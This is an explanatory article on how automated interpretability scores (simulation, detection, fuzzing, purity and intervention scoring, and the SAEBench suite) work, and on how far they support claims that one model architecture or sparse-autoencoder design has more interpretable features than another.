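# Automated interpretability scores as evidence that one model's features are more interpretable than another's

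## What is being compared when one model is called more interpretable

An automated interpretability score measures how well a short written description of one part of a language model predicts when that part is active. Other language models usually write the description and make the predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, average these scores over many parts to compare designs. If the average rises after a change, they often report that the new design is more interpretable. To judge such a report, a reader has to know what the parts are and what changed.

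### Neurons and superposition

Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* outlines how a language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers and passes these through successive layers until the last one produces a new token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this list and add their results back to it: attention, which carries information from one token to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

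Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard MLP as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ turns the residual-stream vector $h$ into a longer vector, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately (the common choice, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector, and its activation is that entry's value after $\sigma$. The neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron therefore has an input side, the text that makes it active, and an output side, the vector it adds. The scores discussed here mostly concern the input side.

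Even counting neurons involves a choice. Many current models use a gated MLP, in which each activation is the product of two computed values and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat every neuron as two features, one for each sign. (A feature, here and below, is any single unit whose activity somebody wants to explain.)

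A neuron that was active only on the word "blue" would be easy to describe. Researchers call such a neuron monosemantic. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. No short description will predict that neuron's activity well.

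The best-known explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines it as a network representing more concepts (the paper calls them "features") than it has dimensions. A network with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. It can still give each concept its own direction, a pattern spread over several neurons, if the patterns are allowed to overlap somewhat. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with a colour space that has only two dimensions, one for red and one for blue, in which a purple such as (1, 1) is a superposition of the two.

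Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once, because overlapping directions then seldom interfere with each other. The 2022 paper tested this on small networks that had to represent five synthetic concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the networks represented only the two most important. As the concepts became rarer, the networks represented more of them, with some interference. Superposition is therefore useful when far fewer concepts are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than concepts in total.

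Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied some of the classic examples. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to model size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, in Cammarata's judgment.

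Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. A famous InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which researchers long took as proof of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The same article reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. Two groups could therefore look at identical activations and report different shares of monosemantic neurons, which complicates any comparison of architectures.

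### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts lie along directions and not along neurons, the natural response is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of a language model, which itself stays fixed. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, slightly simplified, the SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ as

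$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each $i$ is one latent, the SAE's counterpart of a neuron. The encoder computes $f_i(x)$, the strength of latent $i$ on this token, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's fixed direction $d_i$, then adds the results and a constant vector $b$ to get $\hat{x}$. Training reduces both the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and a penalty on the total strength of the latents, which is the sparsity rule. Without this penalty, the SAE could use all its latents on every token, and there would be no reason to expect any of them to have a particular meaning.

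Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The average number of latents active on a token, called L0, was below 300, a tiny part of even the smallest dictionary (the full set of latents). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations but missed some of what the model computes, and even a perfect explanation of every latent would not cover the missing part.

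A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations from themselves. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains transcoders to minimise the squared distance to the MLP's true output plus a sparsity penalty like an SAE's. An SAE latent is part of the model's state at one point, while a transcoder latent is part of a computation. The transcoder latent's encoder vector determines when it is active, and its decoder vector is what it contributes to the output. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

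Researchers have used automated scores to argue for learned dictionaries from early on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) concluded that its latents were more interpretable "by autointerpretation", and Shabalin and Piotrowski say that automated metrics largely motivated the field's move from neurons to dictionaries. If the scores are unreliable, the choice of dictionaries over neurons is in doubt, as well as the rankings among dictionaries.

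The two sorts of unit are also less distinct than this history suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing a model's computations. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many latents are close copies of single neurons, meaning that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. So when a study compares neurons with transcoder latents, some of the units on the two sides are nearly the same.

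### Two kinds of architectural change

Papers use the word "architectural" for changes in two different places, and Barez and colleagues use it for both.

Some comparisons are between language models with different architectures. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an early attempt to make neurons more interpretable, is an activation function that lets strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a stricter rule inside the MLP and keeps only the most active neurons. Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's single MLP with many separate ones and send each token to a few of them. Designers adopt this mainly for efficiency, but it also changes the number of neurons and how often each is used. All of these require training a model with the new architecture, which produces new neurons.

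SoLU also shows how such a change can mislead. According to Barez and colleagues, it made more of the dominant neurons monosemantic, but the suppressed neurons stayed polysemantic at low activation, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again. A description based on strong activations would reflect the improvement in the dominant neurons but not the polysemanticity that remained in the suppressed ones.

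Other comparisons keep the language model fixed and change the dictionary. Most SAE variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per token across a batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, below which the latent counts as inactive. Matryoshka SAEs change how the dictionary is organised, by training nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to work without the rest. A typical example is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which compares standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for the small open model Pythia-160M.

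A better score means different things in the two cases. If only the dictionary changed, the language model computes the same things as before, so a better score shows at most that the new dictionary divides the model's activations into pieces that are easier to describe, not that the model is more interpretable. This comparison is fairly easy to control, because both dictionaries can use the same activations and researchers can match their size and L0.

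If the language model changed, the claim is more ambitious and the comparison is harder to control, because the new model may have learned different things or learned less. *Sparse Transformer* therefore compares its sparse model with more than one ordinary dense model. One has the same validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training), which checks whether the sparse model is easier to describe only because it is worse at predicting text. Another has equally wide MLPs, which tests whether the extra neurons alone account for the gain.

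In a mixed design, researchers train a new SAE on each of two language models and compare the latents, so both the language model and the SAE differ. The same training recipe may suit one model's activations better than the other's, so a gap in scores could come from how well each SAE fits its model, even if neither model is inherently easier to understand.

### From a score to a claim about architecture

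*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides automated scoring into three stages. First, a language model, called the explainer, writes a description of a feature from examples of its activity. Next, a prediction task tests the description. Finally, the scores of individual features are combined into an overall figure. Suppose this procedure gives model A's features an average score of 0.80 and model B's 0.75. Concluding from these averages that A's architecture yields more interpretable features requires four inferences, and the argument fails if any of them does.

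The score has to reflect the quality of the description. It fails to do so if the language model doing the predicting can succeed without the description, or if the score changes with incidental choices in the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines four such choices: the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the explainer model, and the wording of the description. Figures for GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model that has not changed, show how much the measuring tools matter. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two figures rest on different criteria as well as different tools, so the increase does not by itself measure progress, but none of it can be due to a change in the model.

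The description, in turn, has to reflect the feature. It can fail by covering only part of what the feature responds to, or by omitting the feature's effect on the model's output. Cammarata mentions a language-model neuron that activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about sea voyages in general and the steam engines of the period, so "the Titanic" is a good description of only the strong activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John.

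The sampled features also have to represent the model. Nobody scores millions of latents for a routine comparison; *Sparse Transformer* averages over 100 neurons. The inference fails if the sampling method favours features that matter little to the model's computation, or leaves out the awkward ones. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active over 10 million tokens. A researcher has to decide whether to count them against the dictionary or exclude them from the average. Activation frequency poses a subtler problem. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, neuron-like latents make up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all latent activations. Sampling every latent with equal probability would yield almost entirely the other kind, which accounts for only about 42% of activations.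 Weighting the sample by activity would make neuron-like latents the majority, and neither choice is obviously right.

Finally, the difference has to come from the architecture rather than from chance or anything else that differs between the two sides, such as L0, dictionary size or the amount of training. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs with the same design and training data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. If two architectures differ by less than two training runs of the same architecture do, the gap cannot confidently be attributed to design. The survey finds that few reported comparisons have rigorously checked for this.

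## How a language model scores a feature's explanation

Suppose an SAE latent is active on the names of woodwind instruments. In the sentence "She played clarinet solos yesterday", counting each word as one token, its activation is 8 on "clarinet", 2 on "solos" and 0 on the other words. Someone running an automated pipeline does not know that the latent concerns woodwinds and has only lists of activations like these. The pipeline has to produce a description from these lists and then score how good the description is.

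### From activations to a description

The first step is to run the model being studied over a large body of text and record where each feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text, split into passages of 256 tokens. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in an average layer were active no more than 200 times in this sample, and 15% were never active. In SAEs with 16,000 features, only about 10% were active that rarely. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, the figures for the larger SAEs fell to 15% and 1%. The choice of text therefore partly determines which features count toward the average score, and it matters more for large SAEs.

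The explainer then reads some of the passages on which the feature was active and writes a short description. OpenAI's original version used the 20 passages, out of 50,000, with the strongest activations, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, mark the active tokens with delimiters, and list those tokens' activation strengths after each passage.

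The explanation depends on which passages the explainer is given. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' study responds to "buffer" and similar words. Given the passages that activated the latent most strongly, the explainer described the idea of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole range of activation, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character "Buffy". The wider description scored 0.93 on detection, a test defined below on which guessing gives 0.5, while the narrower one scored 0.74. For a latent about food and leftovers, the strongest passages gave a clear description that scored 0.89, while the full range gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Over a test set of more than 500 features, sampling from the full range did slightly better, with a median detection score of 0.74 against 0.72. The choice of explainer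 also matters, and the section on repeated measurement discusses how much.

To test the description, the pipeline needs passages the explainer has not seen, because otherwise a description that just listed the examples would score well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for instance, took the 20 text fragments that activated a feature most strongly, showed five of them to the explainer (GPT-4), and used another five, plus five random fragments, for scoring. It skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the study's 50,000 fragments.

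The scorer then makes a prediction from the description and the held-out passages, without seeing the activations. The methods differ mainly in what the scorer predicts.

### Simulation: a number for every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a language model called the simulator used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token. Later versions typically ask for a number from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, it is

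$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where $a_{st}$ is the real activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. The sums pool all tokens of all passages, so each feature gets one correlation and not an average of one per passage. A score of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale, 0 is the chance level, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to go the wrong way. The simulator does not have to get the scale right, because doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves $r$ unchanged.

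Suppose the explainer described the invented latent as "names of woodwind instruments", and the simulator predicted (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) for the clarinet sentence. The real activations (0, 0, 8, 2, 0) average 2, so their deviations from the average are (−2, −2, 6, 0, −2). The prediction also averages 2, and its deviations are (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). The products of matching deviations add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the prediction, so the score is $60/\sqrt{48 \times 80}$, or 0.97. A broader description, "making music", might lead the simulator to predict some activity on "played" and "solos" as well, giving (0, 5, 10, 5, 0) and a score of 0.86.

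The narrow description missed the weak activation on "solos", but this barely lowered its score. A prediction of activity on "solos" alone, (0, 0, 0, 10, 0), would score exactly 0, even though the latent is active there. Correlation depends mostly on the strong activations, so a description can score very well without covering the weak ones. Polysemanticity that remains only at low activation, as in SoLU models, may therefore have little effect on the score.

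The broad description lost a little for its false alarm on "played", but its overall loss depends on which other passages are scored with the sentence. If we add a five-word passage about tax law, the latent is inactive on it and both descriptions correctly lead to predictions of zero for every word. The pooled scores are then 0.97 for the narrow description and 0.88 for the broad one, which is a slight gain for the broad one. If the added passage is instead "They sang folk songs loudly", the latent is still inactive, but the broad description leads to predictions of (0, 5, 5, 5, 0). Its score falls to 0.71, while the narrow description stays at 0.97. Near misses like this passage reveal that a description is too broad, but a random sample from a large body of text will seldom contain one.

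#### Why the passages are a mixture

Another, more basic problem with random passages is that most features are inactive on nearly all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored each feature on 640 tokens. A random sample of that size will probably contain no strong activations except from the most common features, and without variation in the real activations there is nothing to correlate with. The usual remedy is "top-and-random" sampling, which mixes passages that contain the feature's strongest activations with random ones. Scores from random passages alone were much lower in that study, as they had been at OpenAI, although its SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

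The mixture makes small samples usable, but it often fails to penalise descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested this with units and concepts whose correct labels were known. It added random false labels until each concept covered twice as many inputs as it should, which ought to lower the score on a sound metric. Correlation fell for 99.9% of the units when calculated on a uniform sample, but for only 60% on a top-and-random sample. In the opposite test, which removed half of the correct labels to imitate a description that is too narrow, correlation on the top-and-random sample fell for 88%.

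OpenAI scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model and found just over 1,000, or about one in 300, with a score of at least 0.8. It acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer that OpenAI studied more closely. In the method's first year, OpenAI also used the score to compare architectures, specifically models with different activation functions.

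### Detection: yes or no for a whole passage

In detection, the scorer reads the description and a few passages (five at a time in Paulo and colleagues' version) and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. This is an easier task because the scorer does not have to identify the token where the feature is active or judge how strong the activation is.

The answers can become a score in several ways. Plain accuracy is the share of correct answers. Balanced accuracy averages the results on the two kinds of passage:

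$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\left(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected}\right).$$

If a scorer given the description "names of woodwind instruments" accepts 9 of 10 active passages and 2 of 10 inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Plain accuracy is also 0.85, since 17 of 20 answers are right, but the two match only because the groups are the same size. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, described an early version that used 50 active and 20 inactive passages per feature. With that mixture, a scorer that always answered yes would get 0.71 on plain accuracy but 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the chance level for any mixture.

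A third option is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen active passage higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. Random guessing again scores 0.5. The AUROC adds information only if the scorer gives graded ratings, because with yes-or-no answers it equals balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* prompts its scorer for ones and zeros, so it in effect reports balanced accuracy.

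#### What the inactive passages test

The language model correctly answers yes for the clarinet sentence whether the description is "names of woodwind instruments" or "making music". Detection can distinguish the two descriptions only on inactive passages that mention music. Most pipelines draw inactive passages at random, so the sample may not include any.

Recall is the share of active passages that the scorer accepts, and precision is the share of accepted passages that are active. In the example above, recall is 9 out of 10 and precision is 9 out of 11. But half of the test passages were active, far more than in ordinary text. Suppose the latent is active in one passage out of 1,000. At the same error rates, the scorer would accept 9 of the 10 active passages in a sample of 10,000, along with about 2,000 of the 9,990 inactive ones. Precision would be under half of one per cent, but balanced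 accuracy would still be 0.85.

The same arithmetic explains why balanced accuracy and AUROC did badly in Oikarinen and colleagues' test with extra labels. If a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 inputs and a description fits those 10 and 10 others, half of the description's matches are wrong. But it correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inputs without the concept, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. That is only 0.0005 below a perfect score, and the test required a drop of at least 0.001. On real units, balanced accuracy passed for 54% and AUROC for 59%.

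Detection includes inactive passages, so in principle it measures both precision and recall, as Paulo and colleagues argue. But EleutherAI had already conceded in a blog post that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and that detection and fuzzing share simulation's bias towards recall. The post's example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but few random passages will contain "stop" at all, so they will seldom expose the error. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, and the active passages with "won't" will easily show this.

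EleutherAI proposed harder negatives, such as passages that activate latents whose decoder directions are similar to that of the latent under test. A neighbour of the woodwind latent, for example, might respond to brass instruments. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large share of descriptions did not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours, but they did not include such negatives in their standard score. Another check, generation scoring, has a language model write ten passages that fit the description and measures how many activate the feature. In EleutherAI's trial, a significant fraction of descriptions failed to produce activating text, either because they left out necessary context or because the writing model was too weak.

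#### What the active passages test

The choice of active passages determines whether weak activations affect the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the ten strongest passages for each feature, so a description of only the strong activations can get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues sort the active passages by strength into ten equal groups and take ten from each. On that sample, descriptions written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive text but lost accuracy faster as activation weakened. Testing only the strongest passages would not have shown this loss. Two papers can therefore both report a detection score of 0.85 even if one description covers the full range of a feature's activity and the other covers only its strongest activations.

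### Fuzzing: are the right tokens marked?

Fuzzing keeps detection's yes-or-no format but tests some of the token-level detail that detection leaves out. The scorer sees a passage in which the pipeline has marked certain tokens, and judges whether those tokens fit the description. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones where the feature is active, and in others they are not. Researchers report accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC, with the same chance levels as for detection.

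A correct version of the clarinet sentence would have "clarinet" and "solos" marked. An incorrect version might have "She" and "yesterday" marked, and a scorer given either description should reject it. If the incorrect marks fell on "played" instead, a scorer given "making music" would probably accept the version and lose a point. Fuzzing can therefore penalise a broad description even within an active passage, but only when the incorrect marks fall on a word that seems to fit that description. EleutherAI chose the incorrect tokens at random and used 70 passages, with five correct and two incorrect from each tenth of the activation range.

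Weak activations cause a problem because the standard prompt tells the scorer to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the description. Given the description "names of woodwind instruments", a strict scorer might reject the correct version because "solos" is not an instrument. Some pipelines avoid this by marking only the stronger tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores, marks tokens with at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum activation, according to Chen's reconstruction from the code. With a maximum of 8, the threshold would be 2.4, so "solos" would go unmarked and the narrow description would pass. The rule for placing marks can also reveal the correct answer, a flaw that the section on audits covers.

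EleutherAI also found early on that fuzzing did not work as intended. On individual features, the scorer usually recognised correctly marked passages but failed badly on incorrectly marked ones. The researchers suspected the task was too hard for the scorer. If so, a fuzzing score from a weak scorer mostly measures whether the description seems to fit an active passage, which is close to what detection already measures.

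### Why detection took over

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to handle each token separately. EleutherAI found that simulating a feature on five passages took about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing took about 780 and 12. In its blog post, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at July 2024 prices would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 for the earlier method.

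Those totals seem to assume very few test passages. The post's own rates for Claude are $3,400 per million features for writing descriptions and $2,540 for scoring on five passages, which comes to about $8,900 for 1.5 million features, close to the advertised total. Paulo and colleagues later published rates for a more thorough test, with 100 passages per feature:

| Scoring method | Llama 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
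|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these rates, detection for 1.5 million features with Claude would cost roughly $82,000 and simulation at least $470,000. Detection is still much cheaper, but by a factor of five or six against the cheaper form of simulation, rather than the factor of more than 20 in the headline comparison. The cheaper form also requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which the providers of leading closed models did not supply. A researcher without a local model has to simulate activations one token at a time, which costs 30 to 40 times as much as detection.

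Scoring still costs more than writing the descriptions, even with the cheap methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about $50 on 540 features, with $5 for descriptions and $45 for detection and fuzzing with 100 passages each. That is about nine cents per feature, or more than $90,000 for a million.

Paulo and colleagues also had a statistical argument for yes-or-no scoring. An SAE latent is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that outputs only "active" or "inactive", with the latent's average strength filled in for "active", could account for most of the variance. On this view, simulation uses most of its compute on distinctions of strength that hardly matter, and too little on telling active from inactive text. The argument is good for sparse latents, but it does not hold for a neuron that is active to some degree on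 most text, because a yes-or-no answer then discards most of the information. When a study compares such neurons with SAE latents by detection, the test suits the latents better.

### Purity: what else activates the feature?

In detection, the description makes a prediction and the feature's activity is the answer key. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework with four separate scores, turn this around for the score they call purity. A language model rates passages of ordinary text by how clearly they express the described concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly. The method discards the partial cases, ranks the remaining passages by the feature's activation, and calculates the average precision,

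$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j .$$

Here $j$ indexes the possible activation thresholds, from high to low. The precision $p_j$ is the share of passages above threshold $j$ that express the concept, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all passages expressing the concept that are above that threshold.

Suppose the evaluating model has rated six passages for the woodwind latent, three of which clearly mention woodwinds. If those three have the strongest activations, the average precision is 1. If the latent is polysemantic and also responds to tax forms, woodwind and tax passages might alternate down the ranking, starting with a woodwind one. The precision at the three woodwind passages is then 1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. A random ranking gives a purity of roughly the share of concept passages in the sample, so the same score means less when the concept is common among the rated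 passages.

Because the roles are reversed, "precision" means different things in the two scores. The purity score measures it over the passages that activate the feature, while detection measures it over the passages that the scorer judges to match the description. Suppose a latent activates on both woodwinds and tax forms, but its description is "woodwinds". It has poor precision in the purity score, but poor recall in detection, because the scorer rejects the active passages about tax.

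Purity is also a useful check on simulation. Puri and colleagues found that many existing descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score did slightly better than the whole sample on two of the framework's other measures, but worse on purity. Choosing features by their simulation scores therefore did not select for features with a single meaning. One possible reason is that the explainer that wrote these descriptions had been trained to maximise the simulation score.

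### Intervention scoring: what does the feature do?

All the scores so far measure how well an explanation describes what activates a feature. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its method ignored downstream effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

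Bills and colleagues did have a score that used interventions. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the language model runs, and checks how much the model's predictions of the next token change. Atkinson and Feucht give it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(\text{output with simulated activations},\ \text{true output})]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(\text{output with the neuron's average activation},\ \text{true output})]},$$

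where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output intact, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. It weights errors by their consequences, which correlation cannot do. But it was expensive, and the team mostly relied on correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute. It also still tests a description of the input side.

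Paulo and colleagues' intervention score tests a description of the effect. They increase a feature's activation while the language model writes a few tokens, and compare the result with text that the model writes undisturbed. A second model then estimates how probable the description is, given each text. The score is the average gain,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})] - \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(z \mid \text{text without})],$$

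where $z$ is the description. A score of 0 means that the intervention did nothing to make the description more fitting. The strength of the intervention needs control, because a violent enough push makes the model repeat one word, which is trivially easy to describe. The authors therefore adjust each intervention until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a set average amount.

One latent in the study makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of input, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Both scores can still be right, because the explainer wrote separate descriptions for the two tests, one from activating passages and the other from changes in the output. A low detection or fuzzing score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is uninterpretable,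 since its role may be easier to see in the model's output.

*FADE* includes a simpler, related score called faithfulness. Puri and colleagues set a feature to several strengths, including zero, and have a language model judge what share of the resulting continuations contains the described concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, faithfulness is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, or 0 if that is negative. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot give a feature credit for suppressing a concept.

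### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues calculated five scores for the same 800 descriptions of latents. The latents came from SAEs in four layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with 131,000 latents. Two of the scores are not described above, and both take little compute. Embedding scoring converts the description and each passage into vectors and checks whether active passages lie closer to the description than other passages do. Surprisal scoring checks whether the description makes active passages easier for a language model to predict. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two scores rank the features.

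| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation, which depend on individual tokens, agree well with each other. So do detection, embedding and surprisal, which depend on whole passages. Detection, the new standard, correlates only moderately with simulation, the old one, at 0.44. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude, a stronger simulator, raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.38. EleutherAI's earlier figure of 0.61 is higher, but it is a Pearson correlation between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing, and fuzzing probably accounts for much of the agreement.

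Two examples show why the scoring methods disagree. A latent described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could easily recognise a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because these verbs occur in almost any passage. Another latent, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to tell a marked address from marked ordinary words, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the latent, and the description didn't indicate them.

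The scores also have different scales. In one comparison of explainers by Paulo and colleagues, Llama 70B's descriptions had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.29 on simulation. Descriptions taken at random from other features had medians of 0.51, 0.51 and −0.02. A simulation score of 0.3 and a detection score of 0.75 can both be typical of the same pipeline, so comparing one paper's simulation average with another's detection average makes no sense.

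These correlations also don't establish that two scores would rank two architectures the same way. They come from features of one family of SAEs and measure how closely the scores agree on which of those features have good descriptions. Averages over thousands of features could agree more closely, since disagreements about single features may cancel out. They will not cancel if the architectures differ in a way that affects only one score. For example, a dictionary with many latents for common function words could do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, for the same reason the latent for linking verbs did.

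## Benchmark suites that combine several measures

If two scores can rank the same features differently, a result based on one may not hold for the other. A benchmark suite reports several measures side by side, so readers can see where they agree. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. Most earlier papers had judged new SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. That standard can fail in principle, because an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, but nobody would learn anything from it.

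### The eight measures

SAEBench groups its measures under four capabilities: reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and feature disentanglement.

Reconstruction has a single measure, loss recovered. The benchmark replaces the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction while the model predicts text, and compares the resulting loss $H^*$ with two reference points:

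$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0 and 12.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3, the SAE scores 0.97. Extra active latents make reconstruction easier, so the score means little without the L0.

Interpretability also has one measure, an automated detection score. The pipeline samples 1,000 non-dead latents and records their activity over 2 million tokens, cut into sequences of 128. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a description of each latent and then judges 14 test sequences. Ten of these are random, two contain the latent's strongest activations, and the pipeline samples the other two with probability proportional to activation. The score is the share of correct answers.

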